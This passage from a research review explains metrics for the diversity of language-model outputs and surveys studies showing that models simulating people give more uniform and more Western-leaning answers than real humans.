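The score is 1 if all the answers are the same and $n$ if no two have anything in common. Duplicating every answer the same number of times doesn't change it. In Friedman and Dieng's test, sets of five captions written by different people for the same photograph had an average score of 4.88, so on average a set counted as nearly five different captions. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the method to other values of $q$.

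The Vendi score detects the duplicate molecules that average distance misses, but it can't correct inaccurate similarity values. For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$, so the two suggestions to eat fruit, with a similarity of 0.37, count as 1.86 different ideas, while the kettlebell and the jump rope, with a similarity of 0.71, count as 1.51.

### Sorting answers by meaning

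Another approach is to group equivalent answers and count the groups. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) treat two answers as equivalent unless a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one answer.

They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and used 1,000 of them to train a small model to judge whether two answers are equivalent. To score a set of answers, a program takes them one at a time and compares each with a random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none does. The number of groups after $k$ answers is distinct$_k$, usually with $k = 10$.

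The judge agreed with the human labels on 79% of the 100 remaining pairs according to the main text, but 71% according to an appendix. Its errors can add up as the number of groups grows. If the judge wrongly matched different answers 10% of the time and its errors were independent, a new idea would have a 52% chance of being placed in one of seven existing groups by mistake ($1 - 0.9^7$). The count would then be too low for the most varied sets.

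Zhang and colleagues also combine novelty with quality. They imagine a user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability $p = 0.8$:

$$\text{utility}_k = \frac{n_1 u_1 + p\,n_2 u_2 + \dots + p^{k-1} n_k u_k}{1 + p + \dots + p^{k-1}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 if it belongs to the same group as an earlier answer. Ten different answers of quality 8 have a utility of 8, while ten copies of one such answer have a utility of 1.8, because only the first counts.

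Deng and colleagues assign every idea for a fitness product to a category on each of three dimensions: the area of fitness, the psychological need and the form of the product. For example, a portable dumbbell set for holidays is labelled as strength, convenience and traditional equipment. They used a language model to propose the categories, revised them by hand into nine areas, nine needs and ten forms, and had another model label the ideas. They count the categories that appear (at most 28) and the three-way combinations (at most 810), and report the average number of dimensions on which two ideas differ.

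A coaching subscription for cardio and a piece of smart equipment for strength, both appealing to the wish to make progress, cover five categories and two combinations between them and differ on two of the three dimensions. The two suggestions to eat fruit would probably share all three categories, while the smart kettlebell and the smart jump rope would probably differ only in the area of fitness. Comparing categories would therefore rank the pairs correctly by similarity, but it would also rate the two pieces of equipment as fairly alike.

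The scheme ignores any difference that its three dimensions leave out. The number of categories also can't exceed 28, which the 99 people in one of the experiments reached, so a more varied group couldn't have scored higher on that measure. The number of combinations can go much higher.

### Between sessions and within a session

A pooled score can hide whether the variety is within sessions or between them. Suppose ten people each open a new session with a model and ask for ten ideas. Every session might produce the same ten ideas in the same order, or each session might repeat a single idea ten times, with a different idea in each session. Either way, the pooled output contains ten distinct ideas, each appearing ten times.

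| | Different ideas in all 100 answers | Different ideas among the ten opening answers | Different ideas in one session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same list in every session | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| One idea per session | 10 | 10 | 1 |

A person working alone would much prefer the list of ten different ideas. But if ten companies each developed the model's first idea, the repetitive sessions would lead to ten products and the varied lists to only one, because every list starts with the same idea. Deng and colleagues therefore measure diversity within a session separately from diversity across sessions.

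They measure between-session diversity by applying their category measures only to the first idea from each session, since no earlier idea can have influenced it. For within-session diversity, they count the categories a session has covered after each of its ten ideas and fit a straight line to the counts. The slope shows how many new categories each idea adds on average, up to three. A flat line is a sign of fixation, the tendency to keep returning to the same theme.

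### The shape of a population

Checking one question at a time can miss errors in how answers go together. Suppose half the people in a town are sociable and half are thrifty, and the two traits are unrelated. A simulation in which every sociable person is thrifty can get both proportions right but wrongly link the traits. Xiao and colleagues therefore treat each person's answers to a 44-question personality questionnaire as one point in a 44-dimensional space. They compare the cloud of simulated people with a cloud of 2,058 real people, using three numbers to describe the clouds.

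Coverage measures how much of the human cloud the simulation reaches. Around each real person, draw a sphere just large enough to touch that person's $k$-th nearest real neighbour. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one simulated person:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{N_h} \sum_{j=1}^{N_h} \mathbb{1}\Big[\min_i \lVert x^h_j - x^g_i \rVert \le r_k(x^h_j)\Big]$$

Here $x^h_j$ is a real person, $x^g_i$ a simulated one, $N_h$ the number of real people and $r_k$ the radius of the sphere. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

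The value of $k$ affects the score a perfect simulation would get. If both clouds come from the same population and are equally large, each of a person's nearest neighbours is as likely to be simulated as real. The sphere contains no simulated people only if the nearest $k$ are all real, which happens with probability $1/2^k$. A perfect simulation would therefore score about 0.5 with $k = 1$, 0.97 with $k = 5$ and 0.999 with $k = 10$, so Coverage scores from studies that use different values of $k$ aren't comparable.

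*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) introduced Coverage for image generators, partly because older measures overestimated the region that real data occupy. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) argue that the spheres Coverage draws around real points are still too large. They show two clearly different pentagons of points for which Coverage is a perfect 1.00. In another test, they added visible distortion to 5,000 photographs, and Coverage never fell below 0.99. They propose measuring the distance from each real point to the nearest generated one, so that an exact match scores better than a close one.

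The problem is worst in the tails, where people have distant neighbours and therefore large spheres. Suppose the recluse at (1, 1) on sociability and thrift has his nearest neighbour at (2.5, 2). With $k = 1$, a simulated person at (2.5, 1.9) is much closer to average than the recluse but still falls inside his sphere and counts as covering him. High Coverage is therefore weak evidence that a simulation contains unusual people.

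The Hopkins statistic measures clustering. Pick $m$ random places in the region that the simulated people occupy, and measure the distance from each to the nearest simulated person. Then pick $m$ simulated people and measure the distance from each to the nearest other one. If the first distances add up to $U$ and the second to $W$, the statistic is

$$H = \frac{U}{U + W}$$

When people are scattered at random, the two sums are about equal and $H$ is near 0.5. When people form tight clusters with empty space between them, random places are far from anyone, but most people have a close neighbour. If the distances from random places add up to nine times the distances between neighbours, $H$ is 0.9. If people are spaced in a regular grid, $H$ moves towards 0. The real people in the study had a value of 0.57, so they clustered slightly.

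The random places come from the region that the simulated people occupy, so the statistic doesn't measure how large that region is or where it lies. If every distance between simulated people shrank a hundredfold, $H$ would stay the same.

Local intrinsic dimension measures how many independent ways people differ from those around them. On a line, doubling the distance from a point takes in about twice as many neighbours. On a flat surface it takes in four times as many, and in a room eight times as many. If $r_\ell$ is the distance to a person's $\ell$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

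$$\text{LID} = -\Big(\frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k-1} \log \frac{r_\ell}{r_k}\Big)^{-1}$$

With many dimensions, most of the $k$ neighbours are almost as far away as the furthest one. The ratios are then close to 1, their logarithms are close to 0, and the estimate is large. The estimate for the real people, averaged over the cloud, was 14.4.

Local dimension catches a failure that Coverage misses. Xiao and colleagues draw a single line that winds through a human cloud. The line enters most of the spheres, so its Coverage is 0.89, but its local dimension is about 1 because each point on it differs from its neighbours in only one way. A simulation could produce this pattern if its personas differed only in how far they leaned towards one stereotype, and all their other answers followed from that.

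A high dimension doesn't guarantee success either, because the variation may be in the wrong place. One model in the study had a dimension of 22.3 and the ideal Hopkins value of 0.50, but a Coverage of only 0.06. Its simulated people differed in many ways and were spread out evenly, but almost entirely outside the region where real people's answers fell.

### Random noise

Random answers score well on most of these measures. A string of random words repeats few phrases, and a model that fills in a questionnaire at random gives answers that vary along many dimensions and form no clusters. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can get a high Vendi score.

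Asking each simulated person the same question several times shows how much of the variation in answers is noise. Suppose a shy persona, asked three times to rate its sociability from 1 to 5, answers 1, 5 and 3, and an outgoing persona answers 5, 1 and 3. The six answers span the scale, but both personas average 3, so their descriptions have made no difference. If the shy persona had answered 1, 2 and 1 and the outgoing one 5, 4 and 5, most of the variation would have come from differences between the personas.

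The intraclass correlation expresses this as a share, where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between personas and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among repeated answers from one persona:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Xiao and colleagues asked every persona to introduce itself three times and measured seven features of the language. For the model whose introductions had the highest local dimension, the correlation between introductions by the same persona was only 0.17, so 83% of the variation was noise. The right target is the consistency of real people who do the task more than once, which is below a correlation of 1 because people don't introduce themselves in the same words every time. The model with the steadiest personas, at 0.51, wrote its introductions to a rigid template, so a higher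 correlation doesn't always mean more realistic personas.

### Quality

One way to exclude noise is to count only answers that are good enough. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, call the result effective semantic diversity. If a model produces $K$ answers $g$, $V(g)$ is 1 for a valid answer, and $S(g)$ is its meaning, then

$$\text{Div} = \frac{\big|\{S(g) : V(g) = 1\}\big|}{K}$$

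Meaning is easier to define for computer programs than for stories. Shypula and colleagues wrote 108 tasks that specify a program's input but leave open what the program should do with it, and collected 32 programs per task from each model. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input. Two programs counted as having the same meaning if they returned identical results for every test input.

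The ranking of models depended on the measure. By embedding distance, a base model looked the most diverse, although very few of its programs ran. By effective semantic diversity, models with post-training beat base models, and those trained on people's preferences generally beat those trained only to imitate good answers. But when Shypula and colleagues looked only at programs that ran, those from the preference-trained models were more repetitive. These models scored higher overall because many more of their programs ran.

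An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose two models each write 32 programs. Eight of model A's programs work, and all eight do different things. Model B has 28 working programs, but they do only 14 different things. Model B has the higher effective diversity, at 44% (14 of 32) compared with 25% (8 of 32), even though half of its working programs are repeats. Someone who pays for every attempt should choose model B, but model A might be preferable for studying how wide a model's range is, because none of its working programs are repeats.

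Shypula and colleagues also define a version of the measure that compares programs in pairs. As printed, it counts a working program and a broken one as different, so broken programs can raise the score. A model that produced 16 broken programs and 16 identical working ones would score 0.52, while one that produced 32 identical working programs would score 0.

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) finds that low-quality sentences also make word-level measures of diversity inaccurate, while measures based on meaning stay accurate. It too concludes that researchers should not judge diversity without also assessing quality.

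The strongest objection to a quality threshold is that the model scoring quality may give unusual ideas low scores, so the threshold would remove the ideas that a diversity measure should count. In the appendix to *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, Luo, King and colleagues examined the model that NoveltyBench uses to score quality, which predicts what people will prefer. Among topics for a book on world history, it gave the Enlightenment in Europe 10 out of 10 and Tibetan sky burial 2. Among wedding dresses, it gave a French lace gown 6 and a gender-neutral jumpsuit for a lesbian bride 1.

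Luo and colleagues therefore check only whether an answer is relevant, and they accept partial relevance. Even relevance was hard to judge automatically. Of 108 answers that their automatic judge rated partially relevant, most human judges considered 77% fully relevant. Running a program avoids the problem, because the result doesn't depend on whether the idea is conventional.

When a model simulates people, an answer should pass if a real person might give it, whether or not it is correct. A realistic class of ten-year-olds, for example, has to get some sums wrong, and only data from real children can show how often they give a particular answer.

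### Human baselines

Most diversity scores mean little without a human score on the same task, because the highest possible score may not be the most realistic. One NoveltyBench prompt is a request to roll an imaginary 20-sided die. A model that gave ten different numbers in ten sessions would get full marks, but ten rolls of a fair die give only about eight different numbers on average ($20 \times (1 - 0.95^{10}) \approx 8.0$).

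Eight of the NoveltyBench researchers answered 100 of the benchmark's prompts themselves to provide a human baseline. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars. Because all eight worked or studied at the same institution, Zhang and colleagues regard the variety in their answers as roughly a lower bound for people in general.

The people and the model must also receive the same instructions. Deng and colleagues point out that earlier studies often gave a special prompt to the model but not to the people it was compared with, so nobody could tell whether the prompt would have made people more varied too. In their experiments, people and models saw the same request and gave one idea at a time, with their earlier ideas in view. The researchers also excluded 22 of the 121 participants, who had spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens, since some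 of them might have been asking a chatbot.

Finally, the human sample has to match the people the model is simulating. Xiao and colleagues sampled only people from the United States, whereas their personas came from many countries and often had unusual combinations of traits. The researchers argue that this makes their estimates conservative, because a worldwide sample would be harder to cover. But the mismatch could also lower a model's score unfairly, because an accurate simulation of someone from Japan or Nigeria may fall outside the range of the American data and so add nothing to Coverage.

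## How varied models are when simply asked

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 requests with many good answers, such as a request for a motto, from real chatbot conversations. They ran 100 of these requests 50 times each on more than 70 models, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, and gave detailed results for 25 of the models.

The study used embeddings to measure how similar answers were. Answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different companies' models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models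 gave the same motto for a page about wealth and self-help: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

The metaphors about time are an extreme case. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the 2,150 original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues relabelled. But when they tested newer models on 11 other topics, including love, travel and food, individual models repeated themselves less, on average, on each of those topics than on time.

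The similarity scores also need a better baseline than answers to unrelated requests. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, which raises their similarity even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically score about 0.7. Two models with a similarity of 0.71 could therefore have different ideas. However, pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some repetition remains.

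*Artificial Hivemind* has no human answers to compare with the models'. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They took 390 requests, in 13 languages, that had each been answered by about three volunteers, and gave them to 23 models whose weights anyone can download. Answers from different people had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.750 for different models and 0.857 for one model asked repeatedly. The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, which could have made them look more alike. But when similarity was measured with another embedding model, cutting every answer to 500 characters only reduced the gap between one model asked repeatedly and different people from 0.143 to 0.134.

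Creativity tests give a similar result. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers were much more alike than people's, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the answers' structure.

### One-word answers

One-word answers avoid the problems with embeddings, because two answers either match or don't. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models from more than 20 developers to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as trees or tools, and also to "pick a word". Each model answered every request eight times.

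Oak made up 95% of the trees the models named, and hammer made up 95% of the tools. When the models could pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The less common answers were also alike, with mustard making up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models with American students who had listed members of the same categories about 20 years earlier. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers but only 36% of the students' first answers. For example, 31% of the students listed oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of them, but it appeared only three times in 828 answers from the models. The students' task differed slightly because they listed as many examples as they could, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

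The models do not simply choose the most common word. "Potato" is more frequent in English than "carrot", yet carrot made up 92% of the 828 vegetable answers and potato only four of them. If the models had chosen among their own answers in proportion to how often each word appears in English, the leading answer would have had an average share of 12%, rather than the actual 63%.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how varied a model's answers are, so a single wording is a poor guide to how varied the model is on a subject. When Parikh asked for "a gemstone", 30% of the answers were diamond, compared with 88% when the request was for "a precious stone".

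### Words beginning with F

In a verbal fluency test, people have a minute to say as many words as they can that begin with a given letter. In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, Qiu and colleagues compared the F words produced by 106 people and 34 models. They tested some models both with and without reasoning, for a total of 45 configurations. Each configuration took the test 106 times in separate conversations, and each prompt described one of the participants by age, education and the number of words they had produced.

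The models matched the human average of 16.9 words fairly well, with an average error of at most 10% of that figure in 33 of the 45 configurations. This is weak evidence of human-like behaviour because the prompt told them how many words to give. In a pilot test without that number, they gave far too many.

The models' words were much less varied than people's. Together, the 106 people produced 476 different words, including 201 that only one person said. The most varied model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 226 different words in its 106 lists, and most models produced fewer than 150.

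The models also relied more heavily on their most common words than people did. In tests like this, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$, where $r$ is its rank. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.89 for people, which implies that the tenth most common word is about an eighth as frequent as the first. For the 11 model configurations with enough different words to analyse, $\alpha$ ranged from 1.19 to 1.53, which implies that the tenth word is between a fifteenth and a thirty-fourth as frequent as the first.

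### Why pooling models adds little

If one model lacks variety because all its simulated people share the same knowledge, a mixture of models might do better. Qiu and colleagues tested this by taking each participant's list from a randomly chosen configuration. The 1,000 groups of 106 lists they built this way averaged 179 different words each. This is more than the average of about 117 for the 21 configurations in the main comparison, but less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced alone and only 38% of the human total.

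Pooling answers from several models adds little variety if the models tend to give the same answers. For example, if three models each name a word beginning with F and all choose the same one, the pool contains only one distinct word. The last column uses the inverse Simpson index.

| | fish | fun | frog | fern | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 1.22 |
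| Model B | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 1.22 |
| Model C | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.22 |
| A and B pooled | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0% | 1.23 |
| A and C pooled | 45% | 5% | 45% | 5% | 2.44 |

Models A and B each produce a rare word that the other doesn't, but pooling them halves the frequency of both rare words and leaves "fish" at 90%. Pooling A and C doubles the variety because they share no words.

The real models were more like A and B. For each pair, Qiu and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of shared words by the size of the smaller vocabulary, and the average was 0.74. If two models use 100 words each and share 74, they use 126 different words in total, compared with 200 if they shared none. Among Anthropic's models, the average overlap was 0.90.

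Pooling the models also keeps the number of lists at 106. The pool draws on about 30 configurations, so each supplies only three or four lists. Lists from less varied models therefore replace most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which is why the pool has fewer different words than that model alone.

### Games

Games test what simulated people do as well as what they say. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people had played a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. In each round, a player either cooperates with all neighbours or defects against all. Two neighbours who both cooperate get 7 points each. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. If both defect, neither gets anything.

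The researchers first tried nine models on a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and chose Llama 4 because its overall level of cooperation was closest to people's. Cooperation among its players, as among people, fell after the early rounds and then levelled off. This match is less impressive because the researchers had picked the model for it.

The simulated players differed from one another much less than people did. On the grid, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, while the simulated players averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of 7. The spread stayed about the same when each player had a random temperature, and three different personas didn't change the results much either.

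The simulated players also followed different rules from people. After defecting on the grid, they responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite way from people. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the players with ones who chose at random, the spread on the grid became more realistic, but the rules still didn't match. A policy such as a new reward for cooperating works by changing individual decisions, so a simulation with the wrong rules may predict its effect badly even if it reproduced the totals from before the policy.

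*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 on a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to average 50 should pick 33, and someone who expects the others to reason that way should pick 22. People's choices spread over several of these levels of reasoning, with an average of about 37. At a typical temperature, each model size concentrated on one or two numbers. The largest chose 44.44 almost every time, whatever the temperature. For the smaller models, a higher temperature mostly widened the existing peak without adding further levels.

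In a second game, players decided how much to put into a shared pot over ten rounds. People gave about 0.9 tokens less each round, while the models' average contribution rose slightly at every model size, so even the group-level trend was wrong.

Pooling worked fairly well in Teo's study, unlike with the word lists. Combining simulated players with different settings raised a measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. The most common number differed between model sizes, as it does between models A and C in the table. But a pool with the right amount of spread can still have the wrong mix of strategies. Qwen 2.5 is also an old model family by now, and stronger models may err in a different direction. Teo cites an experiment in which they guessed about 18 on average.

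### Older and newer models

Researchers noticed this uniformity soon after they began using models in place of human participants. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, ran 14 psychology studies on an early GPT-3.5 model, about 1,000 times each. They couldn't analyse six of the studies as planned because the model gave nearly the same answer every time to a central question. For example, it always preferred a kiss from a favourite film star to $50, whereas people in a large earlier replication split almost evenly. The model reproduced the original finding in three of the other eight studies.

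Park and colleagues found that the model gave the same answer to some questions of opinion in nearly every run, as if they had a right answer. They called this the "correct answer" effect. Some of these answers depended on the order of the options. The model called itself strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs, but strongly liberal in 99.3% when the researchers reversed the order. Six of the nine uniform answers they checked stayed the same after such a reversal.

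That model did vary when the question was open. When asked for a long-term goal, it gave answers ranging from becoming fluent in Spanish to achieving financial freedom. But later studies measured open answers systematically and found them repetitive too, in models from many companies, so the problem isn't limited to multiple-choice questions.

Newer models still lack variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models and found an average similarity of 0.805 between repeated answers. Most of these models were released after the ones in the original study. In the fluency test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced 110 different words, about half as many as the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's models don't show the same decline. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 148 words, GPT-4.1 produced 73, and GPT-5.2 produced up to 158.

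Parikh measured how conventional each model is by how often other models give the same answers. A typical answer from GPT-3.5 made up about 24% of the other models' answers, and one from GPT-6.1 Sol about 42%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen models also became more conventional over time. Claude models did too until the fifth generation, when several became less conventional again. Across all the major developers, Parikh found no clear trend when comparing models of similar size.

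The effect of reasoning also varies. Among 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional one-word answers with it on. In the fluency test, turning it on cut the number of different words Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced from 226 to 137, but GPT-5.2's count rose from 139 to 158 at higher reasoning effort. Researchers who simulate people therefore can't assume that the newest model, or the one that reasons longest, will be the most varied or the least.

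### Where the gaps are smallest

In two of the 20 categories that Parikh compared, occupations and countries, the models' answers were no more concentrated than people's. For occupations, 33% of people answered "doctor", as did the models in 32% of their answers. For countries, 66% of the students named the United States, their own country. The models were more varied than the students here, but no more like them. They named the United States only twice in 820 answers and spread the rest over countries such as Japan, France and Canada.

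In the cooperation game, simulated players varied almost as much as people did on a network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. The standard deviation was 15 percentage points for the simulated players and 16 for people. A likely reason is that these players faced more varied situations than those on the grid. Even so, the model matched the human distribution less closely than a simple simulation in which everyone cooperated at random with the same probability, partly because that simulation was designed to have the right average.

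Emotions are another partial exception. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) finds that the Phi and Qwen models' ratings of friendly feelings varied at least as much as people's when the models played people from Mexico or Chile. Overall, though, models varied less than people, and the gap was largest when they played Americans.

Of the 13 languages that Davey and colleagues studied, Basque had the smallest gap. It was also the only one in which different people's answers were more alike than different models'. Some of the models' variety in Basque came from mistakes, because the smallest models often wrote incoherently. The better a model could translate into a language, the more repetitive its answers in that language tended to be, even after the researchers excluded cases where models often replied in the wrong language.

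### Whether one assistant should vary

One objection to these comparisons is that an assistant is a single respondent, so its answers need not vary. Someone who loves oaks would also say "oak" every time when asked to name a tree, and a user who asks once may want the best answer. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) argues that sameness is desirable in some tasks and harmful in others, which partly supports this objection.

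The objection is right about one comparison, which sets 50 answers from one model against answers from several people. This confuses how much one respondent varies with how much respondents differ from each other. Nobody can ask a person the same question 50 times without the person remembering earlier answers. The figure of 0.857 for repeated answers therefore doesn't show that a model varies less than one person would.

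The models are also more alike than people when each model counts as one respondent. Parikh counted each model's most frequent answer in each of 14 categories as its single vote. The top answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. By one measure, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the people.

The 105 models are not independent, since they include 16 versions of GPT, and versions of one model tend to resemble each other. Davey and colleagues avoid most of this problem by comparing families of models from five different developers. Even the least similar pair of families had an average similarity of 0.717, higher than the 0.657 between different people. Similar training text and similar post-training are possible causes.

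The objection also doesn't apply when the task is to play many people. The prompts in the fluency test described 106 different participants, so a good simulation would have varied from one participant to the next.

Davey and colleagues point out that, even for ordinary requests, most people hear from many other people but consult the same model. Asking several assistants may not help much. If three assistants each have a 95% chance of naming the oak, all three will name it about 86% of the time, compared with about 3% for three of the students.

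## Whose behaviour the written record contains

The conditioning view works only if the training text contains, or at least implies, the range of human behaviour. Some people barely appear in the text, and some behaviour is missing or misreported. Other views are in the text but rare, and these are the only ones a prompt can bring out without adding new information.

Two worlds could have exactly the same training text but differ in how the herders of a certain valley behave, if nobody in either world has written about them. In one world the herders share meat equally with their neighbours, and in the other each family keeps its own. The same training on the same text produces the same model, which gives the same probabilities in response to any given prompt, so it must be wrong about the herders in at least one world. If anthropologists have found that most herders elsewhere share, the text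 supports a reasonable guess, but it can't reveal that this valley is an exception. A researcher could supply that missing information by putting an interview with one of the herders in the prompt.

### People who write little

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) cite a United Nations estimate that about 3.6 billion people had no internet access in 2023. They expected models to resemble the people who write most of the web, whom psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). To check, they used the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about subjects such as religion, family and trust. They collected 1,000 answers to each of its questions from an OpenAI model, which the paper calls simply GPT, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations.

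For each nation, Atari and colleagues correlated GPT's answers with people's average answers across the survey, which gave one similarity score per nation. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. For 49 nations, they had a measure of cultural distance from the United States. GPT's similarity to a nation's people tended to fall as this distance increased, with a correlation of −0.70. Distance accounts for about half of the variation in the similarity scores across these nations ($0.70^2 = 0.49$).

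The abstract links this correlation to cognitive tasks, but it comes from the survey answers. *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence* describes the distance measure, which adapts a measure of genetic distance and uses earlier World Values Survey answers. A model that answers like an American will therefore almost automatically be less similar to nations whose answers differ more from American ones, so the correlation adds less than it seems to.

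In one of the cognitive tasks, people see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and pick the two that belong together. People in WEIRD societies are more likely to pair hair with beard, because they are the same kind of thing. Elsewhere, more people pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. GPT's choices were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

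Newer models still lean this way. Atari's team got much the same survey results with newer models and with questions in Spanish, according to IT Brief Australia's *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (2026). The developer's country doesn't seem to matter much either, since *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) finds that US values persist in Chinese models. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers on ten survey questions. Two models refused to answer too many of the questions, and the other ten all fell on the self-expression side, rather than the survival side, of a well-known map of world values. However, their exact positions were unreliable. Changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between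 real countries.

None of these results shows that the training text lacks other cultures. Atari and colleagues didn't tell GPT which country's people to imitate, so they measured its typical answer. A model that could portray Ethiopians perfectly would have got the same result if it answered like an American by default.

In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI models how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire about moral values such as care, loyalty and purity. The models overestimated moral concern in some Western countries, including the United States and Canada, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models still underestimated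 non-Western values when the researchers used local languages. The main human sample came from an online survey, so people without internet access are probably missing from the comparison too.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) finds that naming a country moves a model's answers towards that country's position, but not far enough. Changing the language also changes the answers, but Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) find that the resulting variety doesn't preserve the moral differences between nations.

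Models may nevertheless contain more information about other cultures than their answers show. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares distances between 43 countries in models' internal states with distances based on the World Values Survey. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, compared with 0.25 for geographic distance alone. So the models picked up some information from their training text about which countries have similar values. But this information could have come from outsiders' descriptions, and a model could represent two countries as similar without representing how people in either would answer.

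Gaps also exist within rich countries. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak, 2023), an early study, compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. The typical mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it persisted when the prompt specified which group the model should represent. The models reflected some groups' views poorly, including those of people over 65 and widowed people.

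Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models much more broadly. They combined 20 datasets, including the one from Santurkar and colleagues, with participants from more than 130 countries. For each question, the model had to predict what share of a group chose each answer. The score compares its error with the error of a guess that all answers are equally common:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

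TVD is the total variation distance, $P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ is the model's prediction and $U$ is the even split. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by an average over each dataset.) A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even split scores 0. A model can score high even if it leaves out rare answers. On the council's question about the bridge, a prediction of 71% for a tax, 29% for a toll and 0% for the ferry would score about 95.

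The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models did worse than they would have by predicting an even split between the answers. Scores rose with model size, so today's models may well do better. Describing a specific group made predictions less accurate. The drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are, 1.5 for age and 1.2 for gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed strongly, so the usual drop is probably smaller. Religious people have written a great deal, which suggests that a shortage of text is not the main reason for the largest drop.

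For people who really are missing from the written record, the remedy is to collect data from them. Psychologists have the same problem. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) point out in *The cultural construction of "executive function"* that data on how children develop cognitive control come almost entirely from societies with universal schooling. When they gave the usual tests to children in rural communities without schools, they found profound differences, some of them qualitative. A model trained on the existing literature would probably not have predicted these differences.

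Even a small human sample can help correct a model's predictions. Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration, in which researchers measure the model's errors on people who have answered and use them to adjust its predictions for the rest. They also describe proposals to use models without such a sample to study hard-to-reach groups, for which errors are most likely and hardest to detect.

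### What people do but don't write down

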